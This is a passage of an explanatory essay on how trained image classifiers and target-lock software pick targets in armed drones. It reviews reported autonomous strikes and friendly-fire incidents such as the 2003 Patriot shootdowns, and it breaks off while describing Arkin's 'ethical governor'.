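An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a score for each of several categories. The computer stores the picture as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each point. The program multiplies and adds these numbers in many successive layers. The multipliers, called weights, determine the result, and a classifier can have millions of them. They start out random, so the first scores are useless.

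People collect pictures and label each one, for example as "tank", "lorry" or "tractor". In training, the computer runs a labelled picture through the program and compares the scores with the label. If the picture shows a tank but "tank" scores only 0.2, the computer works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have raised that score, and moves the weight a tiny step in that direction. It repeats this with the other pictures, many times, until the scores mostly match the labels. Engineers then test the program on labelled pictures that they kept out of training.

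The last layer produces one raw number for each category, and a standard formula turns these into scores:

score of category i = exp(zᵢ) ÷ [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

- zᵢ is the raw number for category i.
- n is the number of categories.
- exp(z) is about 2.718 multiplied by itself z times.

If the raw numbers are 4 for "tank", 2 for "lorry" and 1 for "tractor", the score for "tank" is 54.6 ÷ (54.6 + 7.4 + 2.7), or about 0.84. People also set a threshold, and at 0.8 the drone would treat this object as a tank. With a lower threshold, it would miss fewer tanks but mistake more tractors for tanks.

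Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes a drone whose software produces a "high probability match" to enemy hardware. The word "probability" overstates what the score means, because the formula makes the scores add up to one whatever is in the picture. A combine harvester belongs to none of the three categories above, but the program has to divide its score among them and may give "tank" 0.9. Designers can add a category for "none of these", but the program has to learn that category from examples too, and no collection of examples includes everything that might appear in front of a camera.

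The resulting profile is spread over all the weights, and usually no single weight represents a turret or a track. Engineers can show the program a picture and record the score, but they can't read the rule that produced it from the weights. The analyst Oleksii Hetman, in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, describes drones that compare camera images with examples uploaded earlier and do not "understand" the situation. A drone with a trained classifier makes this comparison less directly, because it carries the weights and not the pictures. The weights retain whatever features helped to separate the labels, which may not be the ones a person would have chosen.

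A trained classifier's output changes with the picture, much as a heat-seeking missile's course changes with the heat it detects, but its weights normally stay the same in flight. They change when developers retrain the program on the ground. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that machine learning systems adapt in real time, but for a trained classifier this is normally true only of its output. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Україна розширює застосування ШІ на фронті*, more than 100 Ukrainian companies train their programs on real data from a defence ministry store called Brave1 Dataroom. It contains pictures taken by ordinary and thermal cameras in varied weather and at different times of day, with a focus on aerial targets.

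### Target lock and machine selection

Many drones with image software do a narrower job called target lock, in which an operator marks an object on the drone's video and the drone keeps following it. Typically, the software stores the marked patch of the picture, looks for the closest match in the next frame, and steers toward it. Because it compares the object with how it looked a moment earlier, it doesn't need to classify the object and will follow whatever the operator marks. As the drone gets closer, the object looks larger and appears from a different angle, so the software has to keep updating the stored patch. If a lorry passes behind a tree, part of the tree can get into the patch, and the drone may end up following the tree.

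In machine selection, people specify a category of target and an area, and the software picks the object, as in the Brimstone missile's radar mode. With target lock, the operator has seen the specific object she means to destroy, such as a particular lorry.

Human and machine selection of targets can look alike on a screen. Delo's *Napadalni droni z umetno inteligenco so tu* describes footage from Ukraine in which coloured boxes surround people and vehicles, sometimes with a label and the option "engage". The software finds and classifies the objects, then the operator marks one and presses a button. A programmer who removed the button would turn this into machine selection without changing the hardware.

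Some systems fall in between. UNIAN's *Має банк памʼяті* reports that a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters his system had trained on motorcycles and cars. If he places his mark while the drone is two or three kilometres away, the system adjusts to the target. Mex chooses a vehicle, but the software determines which object his rough mark refers to. This hardly matters on an empty road, but in traffic the drone might attack the car next to the one he meant.

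### Drones that finish an operator's attack

An ordinary attack drone depends on a radio link that carries video to the operator and commands back. Russian and Ukrainian forces jam each other's links, and many drones lose contact just before they hit, but target lock lets them complete the attack without the link.

Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, drawing on the *New York Times*, describes an attack near Borysivka, an occupied village in the Kharkiv region. Jamming had stopped two ordinary drones that another pilot sent against a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses. An operator called Lipa then flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a company led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. He selected the target and pressed a button. The link failed, but the Bumblebee flew on and exploded against the target while a second drone filmed it.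 It is unknown whether the explosion hit any soldiers inside. The company counts more than 1,000 combat missions for the Bumblebee, but that figure doesn't show how many succeeded. There is also evidence of the drone from the Russian side, where a technical report described its high-quality electronics.

The same company makes the Hornet, a medium-range strike drone that communicates through the Starlink satellite network. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, citing Business Insider, reports that a steep dive can turn the Hornet's antenna away from the satellite. The operator may then lose contact even without jamming, and target lock completes the dive. TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, adds target lock to other drones. The operator chooses the target before the module locks on. The Latvian Blaze interceptor, by contrast, destroys itself if its link breaks.

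Such drones spread quickly. *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a 2024 Reuters report published by the Christian Science Monitor, found that they made up only a small part of the Ukrainian fleet. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* judged that neither side was using AI drones at scale. That September, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that Ukraine's could not yet hit moving lorries. By November 2025 Reuters was reporting thousands of Ukrainian drones with automatic guidance. In August 2026 the defence ministry counted more than 70 types of system with AI or machine vision in use against Russian targets, according to Inshe TV's *Розумна зброя* (2026). The ministry wants every drone at the front to have these features. It says that a person makes the final choice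 of target, but an industry body quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Рої дронів та "розумна" навігація* in October 2026 made that claim only for most combat systems.

Operation Spiderweb is harder to classify. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in lorries and launched them at military airfields, where by its own count they hit 41 aircraft. UNIAN reports that, according to Ukraine, some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along pre-planned routes, and their warheads activated automatically when the drones detected targets. Satellite pictures confirmed that aircraft had burned, but they can't show whether a person or software steered the drones. People had chosen the airfields and routes, but Ukraine's statement doesn't make clear whether they had also assigned each drone an aircraft.

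In October 2026 Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, published Kuzakov and Martyshchenko's report on the army's use of AI, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"). The title could describe a machine that selects its own targets or a drone that finishes an attack its operator has approved. The report opens with a quotation from someone who is pleased that the AI can spot a target a kilometre away, before he can see it himself, and guide with a little square on the screen. This fits the second reading better, since somebody is still watching the screen.

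Published hit rates are hard to interpret. A photo caption in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* says that drones that intercept other drones have success rates "as high as 95%" with AI assistance, but it doesn't give the number of flights, the type of target or what counted as success. That figure is easy to confuse with another 95% reported by UNIAN, which measures how much of an interceptor's work is automated. In June 2026 the defence ministry said that one company had automated 95% of an interceptor's engagement cycle, with an operator choosing the target and ordering the attack.

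### Reports that a machine chose the target

The first widely reported case comes from fighting in Libya in 2020. In its final report of March 2021, the UN Panel of Experts monitoring the arms embargo wrote that combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition with image recognition. According to the panel, such systems could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

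The panel did not establish that a drone had killed people autonomously, though many newspapers concluded that one had. It described what operators had programmed the systems to do, but identified no attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its target and attributed no death to one. It also wrote that the systems had "remotely engaged" the convoys, which could mean that operators were in control. STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button.

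Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, has made a more definite claim about a test in 2024. He told *New Scientist*, as quoted in Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026), that ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres toward the front and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them with no link or video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. UNITED24 Media adds that operators later flew other drones over the area, near Bakhmut, and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. The target profile hardly had to distinguish between people, because humans had already decided that anyone in the area could be killed.

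Kokhanovskyy, who supplied the technology, said that the test was never repeated on a larger scale. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. UNITED24 Media reports that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has nevertheless said that Ukraine is testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, which suggests that the rules allow tests.

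There is more physical evidence for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that a small Molniya drone flew toward a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officers and investigators say operators had programmed it to fly to that station, and that it would then have picked its exact target, probably propane tanks, by itself.

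The investigators found that the drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for receiving commands. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that the missing antennas alone would not prove their case, because a drone without an antenna could fly a programmed route. The stored pictures of the terrain don't prove it either, since they were meant to keep the drone on course. The important finding is the code, which the investigators say showed what kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

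Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. *New York Times* reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia identified them as its Jetson Orin model. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the reporters' article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Russia has not acknowledged the attack. The analyst Kateryna Bondar called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind.

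Even if the investigators are right, this was a limited form of selection. In the UN expert group chair's terms, the tanks at one named petrol station are closer to a specific group than to a class of targets. The deaths are also weak evidence about image recognition, because the drone never reached the tanks. People sent it to a petrol station in a city, and it failed to get round a building.

Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises President Zelenskyy on technology, told an interviewer that Russia also used the V2U, another AI-controlled drone, against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026 (Gwara Media, *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says*, 2026). His account is informed, but it comes from one side and is not supported by wreckage like that which journalists saw in Zaporizhzhia.

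A test in Sweden in January 2026 is a clearer example of a machine selecting a target, though it did not take place in war. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), relaying a TechRadar report, describes a small BAE Systems drone running software from Scaleout. Over a snowy range, the drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. People had set the limits of the mission, and a pilot with a working link to the drone stood by but did not intervene.

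| Case | What people chose | What the machine reportedly chose | Who says so | What others have confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | UN Panel of Experts | No attack in which the drone chose |
| Test near Bakhmut, 2024 | An area | Soldiers and a truck | The drone maker | Nothing |
| Operation Spiderweb, 2025 | Airfields and routes | Unclear | Ukraine | Damage to aircraft, but not the role of AI |
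| Swedish range, January 2026 | The limits of the mission | An armoured vehicle | Scaleout, through TechRadar | Nothing on the hit in BAE's press release |
| V2U, Kharkiv, May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Beskrestnov | Nothing |
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | One petrol station | Probably propane tanks | Ukrainian officers and investigators | The computers in two similar drones |

Only the man who supplied the drones has described them attacking whatever they found in an area of the front. The case with the most physical evidence involves a choice among objects at a single address. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, seems right that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield. She considers a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them plausible within a few years.

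### Background, unfamiliar conditions and deception

Training rewards any pattern that separates the labels, even if it has nothing to do with the object. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin demonstrated this in 2016 with a classifier for wolves and huskies. They chose training pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and the program learned to detect snow. It classified eight out of ten test pictures correctly, and its two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without any. The researchers showed these results to 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning, and ten said they would trust the program. After the students saw which parts of each picture had determined the answer, only three did.

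A classifier can learn to recognise the background of its training pictures instead of the target. If most pictures of tanks show muddy fields and most pictures of cars show streets, it can score well by recognising mud. A weapon that uses it may then miss a tank in a street and attack a tractor in a field. Pilots would see nothing wrong as long as they flew over terrain like that in the training pictures. A story about an army program that learned to recognise cloudy days instead of tanks illustrates this danger, but it is probably a legend, since nobody has traced it to a real project.

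Unfamiliar conditions cause errors even when a classifier has learned the right object. Reuters found that the performance of Ukraine's systems depended on weather and terrain, and a system in a US Air Force test had trouble recognising targets from a new angle. The drone expert Vadym Kushnikov told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone had trained in virtual reality, where smoke, dirt and broken buildings may not look as they do in a bombed city. Wars also produce new objects. Since 2024 Russian crews have covered some tanks with large metal sheds to protect them from drones, and a classifier trained only on bare tanks could mistake one for a barn.

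People can also deceive a classifier. In 2018 Anish Athalye and his colleagues made a plastic turtle with a calculated surface pattern, and a standard classifier classified it as a rifle from most angles. A human would see only a turtle. Cruder methods work too. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes American marines who spent six days walking in front of a camera system so that engineers could improve its detection of people. Then eight of them tried to reach it undetected. Two turned somersaults for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight, because its training examples showed people walking.

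A flare exploits a rule that the missile's engineers wrote and understand. The engineers who trained the camera system did not know that it had learned to recognise a person as something like an "upright walking figure" until the marines got past it. They could add somersaults to the training pictures, but this would not reveal what else was missing.

### Rare targets among many objects

Most of a classifier's target reports can be wrong, as with the fixed profile on a busy road, even if the classifier works as well in battle as in training. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 1,000 objects, 10 of them military vehicles. The classifier detects 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly reports 2% of the other objects as military vehicles.

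- Correct detections: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False detections: 990 × 0.02 = 19.8
- Share of detections that are correct: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 19.8) = 0.32

On average, only about a third of the objects the classifier reports are military vehicles. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 98% accurate, because it classifies about 980 of the 1,000 objects correctly. Nearly all of those 980 are ordinary objects that it correctly ignored.

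A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes the drone miss more vehicles. If it lowers detection to 80% and false alarms to 0.2%, the drone will find eight of the vehicles and wrongly flag about two other objects. About 80% of its detections will then be right, but two vehicles will escape. An army that badly wants to stop those two has a reason to lower the threshold. Checking more frames may not help much, since a tractor that resembles a tank in one frame will probably resemble one in the next.

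Under the first threshold, the system would mark about 29 objects, 20 of them false detections. An operator who checked each one could reject the false ones if she had time and a clear picture. If a drone instead attacked the first object it detected, without this check, about two times in three that object would not be a military vehicle.

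## Cases in which a weapon hit what nobody meant it to hit

Weapons with much simpler target profiles than a trained classifier's have destroyed an airliner, a supply ship and friendly aircraft. Inquiries and witnesses have described several of these attacks in enough detail to show where the weapon's behaviour departed from what people wanted.

### A container ship in place of an aircraft carrier, 1982

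On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine navy pilots set out to sink one of Britain's two aircraft carriers, HMS Hermes or HMS Invincible. Each jet carried an Exocet, a French anti-ship missile. Both missiles hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship that the British government had requisitioned to carry aircraft and stores. Twelve people aboard died.

The pilots aimed at a radar echo. According to the website Atlantic Conveyor's *Modelling the Argentine Exocet Attack of 25th May 1982*, which draws on research by Gordon Brooks, they flew low to avoid British radar and climbed twice to use their own. On the second climb, their radar showed one small ship with two large ones behind it. They picked the largest echo, fed its position to the missiles, fired and turned for home. Brooks plotted the ships' bearings and distances and concluded that the small echo was most probably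 the frigate Ambuscade, and the large ones Hermes and the Conveyor. Hermes was the bigger of the two, so the pilots had probably picked the ship they wanted. The archive summary of the Ministry of Defence's *Falklands*, a situation report that Hermes sent that evening, also gives Hermes as the target.

This type of Exocet flies toward a stored position and locks on only near the end. In the reconstruction, the two missiles switched on their radars about five miles short of where Hermes had been. By then, Hermes and Ambuscade had fired chaff, decoy clouds of metallised strips that reflect radar. Hermes had also turned her bow toward the missiles, which made her echo smaller. The Conveyor had no chaff and was turning almost side-on. The missiles may have followed the chaff at first, then searched again and locked on to the Conveyor because her echo was now larger. Witnesses on Hermes's bridge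 saw them head for the carrier's bows and veer away at the last moment.

Nobody could call the missiles back, but the Conveyor's course probably affected which ship they hit. They were coming from a bearing of 310 degrees. To point her stern at them, the Conveyor had to turn 40 degrees to port, from course 170 to course 130. Hermes ordered her to turn to port onto course 040. The Atlantic Conveyor website suggests that somebody confused a turn of 40 degrees with a course of 040, but nobody has confirmed this. Admiral Woodward, who commanded the carrier group, later said that the course made no sense to him and that he would have countermanded it. According to Atlantic Conveyor's *The Conveyor's Last Voyage*, Captain Layard, the senior naval officer aboard the Conveyor, asked Hermes where the attack was coming from and got no answer.

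According to another page of the Atlantic Conveyor website, the British board of inquiry set out to discover what more could have saved the ship after the missiles hit, which is a separate question from why they hit her. Five days after the ship was hit, Argentina fired its last air-launched Exocet in another attempt to hit a carrier.

The Conveyor was a lawful target. Ten helicopters burned aboard the ship, so British troops had to cross the islands on foot. But a neutral freighter of the same size in the same position would probably have attracted the missiles too.

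### Siberia Airlines flight 1812, 2001

On 4 October 2001, Ukrainian forces on the Crimean coast were firing anti-aircraft missiles at a target drone during an exercise. A Russian airliner flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk was crossing the Black Sea about 250 kilometres away. One of the missiles, a Soviet-built S-200, exploded just above the airliner and killed all 78 people aboard.

A radar on the ground holds a beam on the target, and the S-200's seeker follows the reflection. By the usual account, another missile destroyed the drone while the S-200 was in flight. The airliner was in much the same direction, and the S-200 then followed the beam's reflection from the airliner. The ground radar could track direction and speed without measuring distance, which may be why the crew did not notice that the reflection was coming from far outside the exercise area. In another version, the radar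 was following the airliner from the start. In both versions, the seeker followed the kind of reflection it was designed to follow, but from the airliner instead of the drone.

Unlike the Exocets, this missile depended on a beam from the ground throughout its flight, so the crew could have stopped the attack by switching the beam off. They had a few minutes to do so, but the time was useful only if they knew what the beam was pointed at. The organisers had a better opportunity to prevent the accident before the exercise, by closing all the airspace the missile could reach. The airliner was on an ordinary air route, so the area they closed must have been smaller than that.

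Ukraine's armed forces at first denied responsibility. The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates air accidents in much of the former Soviet Union, concluded that an S-200 warhead had brought the airliner down. The Ukrainian defence minister resigned, and the country stopped test-firing its larger air-defence missiles for several years. Ukraine paid compensation to the victims' families without accepting legal liability. Ukrainian courts later rejected the airline's claim because they did not consider the cause proven.

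### A Tornado that fitted the description of a missile, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system in which a radar tracks objects, a computer classifies them, and a crew watches the results on a screen and controls missile launches. Its mission during the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and called this a substantial success. The batteries had no orders to defend against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

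Late on 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the object an electronic challenge and received no reply. They fired a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, says the Patriot crew had complied with their rules for self-defence.

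The crew wanted to destroy a missile that was about to destroy their radar. The computer could only measure how the object was flying and whether it answered. Its criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them when it began to descend toward its base. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, it descended rapidly from 23,000 feet and was about 16 miles, or one minute's flying time, from the battery. From the ground, an aircraft coming in to land and a missile diving at a radar can both look like a fast object descending toward the observer.

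The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Tighter criteria would have lowered the risk to aircraft but raised the risk from any missile Iraq had hidden. Engineers who write one set of criteria for every possible war have a reason to make them broad, since they don't know where the battery will fight, but nobody had narrowed the criteria for this war. The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, concludes that automatic systems "will work within the parameters given to them".

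### Identification that failed on both sides

The electronic challenge is part of Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), the system of radio queries and coded replies that air defences use to recognise friendly aircraft. Several modes can operate in parallel. In Iraq, all coalition aircraft used the unencrypted Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted Mode 4.

The Patriot battery could interrogate in Mode 4, but the Tornado didn't answer. The RAF board concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have set off a cockpit warning. The ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working, and the navigator had checked the switches at the proper times. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during the mission.

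The battery could not use Mode 1 either, because it had not loaded the codes. The board believed that this made the accident more likely. But the missing codes would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled all the modes at once, because the Tornado could not then have replied to a Mode 1 query.

IFF can only confirm friends, but the Patriot's criteria included the lack of a reply among the signs of a hostile missile. That is reasonable if friendly equipment nearly always works, but the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war. The Board was not surprised, since many exercises had shown the same problem, but it was puzzled that nobody had ever found the resolve to fix it.

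The two countries' accounts differ in emphasis. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the British aircraft's equipment and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story. The British summary also states that the equipment failed and that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack, but it lists the Patriot's criteria first among the contributory factors. Both accounts can be right, because the Tornado might not have needed to reply if the criteria had been narrower.

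### A crew trained to trust the system

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The RAF board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the object had been a missile, and the crew had no way to know that it wasn't.

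A second look by a person is most useful when the person knows something the computer doesn't. This crew's training had covered generic threats, much like the computer's criteria, and had not focused on Iraq's own weapons or on recognising false alarms. They also had little outside information, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF wasn't working.

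The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the machine was acting apart from its crew. The Defense Science Board did write that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that its operators had learned to trust the software, which SpaceNews summed up as too much autonomy. But the battery's crew launched the missile at the Tornado, and they could have refused. Their approval added little protection because they had been prepared to accept the computer's answer.

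The board thought such a design suited heavy missile attacks, when people can't examine every track. But in this war, the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged. If each of the roughly 60 Patriot units had observed every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million chances (41,000 × 60) to make a mistake. An error rate of one in a million would then have produced two or three shootdowns.

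Patriot fired at nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five of its 11 targets was friendly. It was very safe when measured by sorties, with one friendly aircraft shot down for every 20,500, but a crew about to fire would have needed to know the share of targets that were friendly.

### Two batteries that agreed, 2003

The second shootdown came eleven days after the first, on 2 April 2003, as two US Navy F/A-18 fighters were flying back to their carrier from near Karbala in central Iraq. A Patriot battery mistook one for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the fighting, detected the aircraft, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The command centre ordered two missiles launched, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

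The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official summary as saying that the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". They were all detecting the same object, but it was a Navy jet. A second battery's report makes the evidence much stronger only if the two batteries are unlikely to make the same mistake together. If each battery independently misclassified one aircraft in a thousand, both would misclassify the same aircraft one time in a million. If the aircraft's flight or the batteries' common software misled them both, the second report might add almost nothing.

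The summary does not explain how a fighter was mistaken for a much faster missile, so it is unclear whether the profile, the radar data or the operators were mainly at fault. It also lists violations of procedure, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Central Command decided not to punish anyone.

Between those two incidents, an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired an anti-radiation missile at its radar. The crew that shot down the Tornado had feared this kind of attack, but from the enemy.

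### What the inquiries changed

The RAF board made 12 recommendations. Those the ministry published include research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail, and closer coordination between the people who plan the use of airspace and those who run operations in it. The head of RAF Strike Command added a check of every aircraft's IFF after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure. In May 2004 the ministry said it was carrying these out. None of the published measures narrows the Patriot's criteria. Those belonged to the US Army, so the British could only send their full report and follow up on what the Americans did.

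The Defense Science Board called for fixing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and improving the links between air-defence systems. It also wanted new software, displays and training to give operators more oversight and control. More control alone would not have helped the Tornado much, because the operators already had the final say. They needed better information and a reason to doubt the symbol on the screen, which the links and training were meant to supply.

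### A missile that nobody meant to launch, 2016

On 1 July 2016, a petty officer on a Taiwanese patrol ship in harbour at Kaohsiung meant to practise a simulated missile launch, but the system was in combat mode instead of training mode. It fired a real Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile, which went through the wheelhouse of a fishing boat about 75 kilometres away without exploding. The captain died, and three other men were injured.

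The launch was supposed to be a drill with no real target, but nothing aboard the missile could have indicated that. Its radar seeker searches for the echo of a ship, and according to the navy, it scanned the sea ahead and locked onto the fishing boat. No one could intervene after the launch. The petty officer's supervisor had left him to work alone, and a second person at the console might have noticed which mode it was in. The navy disciplined officers and promised stricter supervision of drills, and prosecutors charged the petty officer and two superiors with causing a death by negligence.

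### Friendly fire in the Red Sea, 2024

On the night of 22 December 2024, in an incident that resembles the Patriot cases, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American Super Hornet fighters returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the first fighter's crew ejected and the second missile missed. The ship also targeted a third fighter but did not fire at it. The US Navy published its investigation in December 2025.

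The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet just after the Houthi movement in Yemen had attacked the cruiser's force. The Gettysburg had misidentified the fighter as one of the Houthis' anti-ship missiles, according to Newdick (2026) in *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*. Investigators found the incident entirely avoidable. They blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment, and judged that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation. The cruiser had been away from the carrier and rejoined the force in the Red Sea only three days before the incident, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

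The missiles went where the ship's crew sent them. The mistake came before the launch, as it did when USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988.

### Sorting the causes

These incidents have four kinds of cause, and most of them have more than one.

| Incident | Wrong profile | Right profile, wrong object in view | Failed identification | Human error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Conveyor, 1982 | No | Yes: another large ship | None attempted after launch | Possibly the order to steer 040 |
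| Flight 1812, 2001 | No | Yes: an airliner in the radar beam | The crew did not recognise the airliner | Too small a closed area |
| Tornado, 2003 | Yes: criteria for missiles worldwide | No | Yes, on the aircraft and in the battery | Training and planning more than the crew |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Unexplained | Unexplained | Yes | Each post relied on the others |
| Taiwan, 2016 | No | Yes: a fishing boat | None attempted | Yes: wrong mode, no supervisor |
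| Gettysburg, 2024 | No finding | No | Yes | Yes: poor awareness and communication |

The line between the first two columns isn't sharp, since any profile that lets in the wrong object could be called too broad. A practical test is whether designers could have excluded that object using what the sensor already measured. The RAF board thought they could have come closer to excluding the Tornado by basing the criteria on Iraq's weapons. The Exocet's radar measured little more than the size and position of an echo, so a tighter rule would not reliably have separated Hermes from the Conveyor. The remedy would have been a better sensor, or a decision not to fire with other large ships nearby.

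Newdick recalls a simpler case, in which the target profile was sound but the wrong object was in view. During an exercise in 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx gun shot down an American A-6 jet that was towing the gun's practice target.

"Human error" is the least informative column, because people also wrote the profiles and designed the identification friend or foe (IFF) system. It is most useful when someone made a mistake during the incident that existing procedures should have prevented, as in Taiwan. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made no such mistake.

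### Accidents or failures of alignment

Armed forces usually describe these events as accidents, in which a weapon, like any other dangerous machine, kills people when several faults coincide. The RAF inquiry supports this view, since it found a broken transponder, missing codes and radio equipment still in transit. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that complicated systems that leave little time to recover will sometimes fail through combinations of small faults that nobody foresaw. A Patriot battery with a minute to decide whether to fire fits his description well.

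The weapons can also be described as misaligned. One way to compare the two descriptions is to ask what would have happened if every part had worked and everyone had followed the rules. In Taiwan, there would have been no launch, and "accident" explains nearly everything up to that point. On the Argentine side in 1982, as far as anyone knows, every part did work and the pilots made no mistake. The missiles still hit a ship the pilots had not selected, because the missiles were built to pursue a large echo. It is fair to call that an accident, but the word doesn't explain why the missiles veered away from the carrier.

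The Tornado was shot down because its transponder failed and because the US Army's weapon treated the lack of a transponder signal and a steep descent as signs of a missile. A working transponder would have saved the aircraft, but the same fault in an airliner would have been harmless anywhere except near a weapon with those criteria. If the RAF had repaired the transponder and the US Army had left the criteria alone, the next aircraft with a dead transponder would have been in the same danger.

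The remedy also depends on the description. People who see an accident add checks, repair equipment and supervise drills, while those who see a failure of alignment change the profile or the sensor, or keep the weapon away from places where the profile fits the wrong things. Ukraine's closed area in 2001 was an inadequate measure of this last kind.

The word "alignment" can make a badly written list of criteria sound like a machine's own failing, which lets the people who wrote the list escape blame. For the Patriot, it is more accurate to say that engineers and commanders left criteria in place that did not suit the war. The word is easier to defend when it describes what a weapon does in flight. An unguided rocket fired by mistake from Kaohsiung would most likely have fallen into empty sea, but the Hsiung Feng III, by the navy's account, searched for a ship and steered into one.

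## Ways of writing human intent into the machine

In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado because criteria written in advance to describe enemy missiles also fitted an aircraft coming in to land. Researchers have looked for better ways to tell a weapon what people want. They have written the law of war as rules that block an attack, trained programs by awarding points, built programs that imitate the decisions of trusted people, and used language models to turn a commander's words into tasks for machines.

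### Rules that can block an attack

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an "ethical governor" in the late 2000s with money from the US Army's research office. He named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, so it can block or alter an attack but never start one. It takes each proposed attack through five steps:

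1. It checks that the recognition software is certain enough of what the target is. People set the required certainty before the mission.
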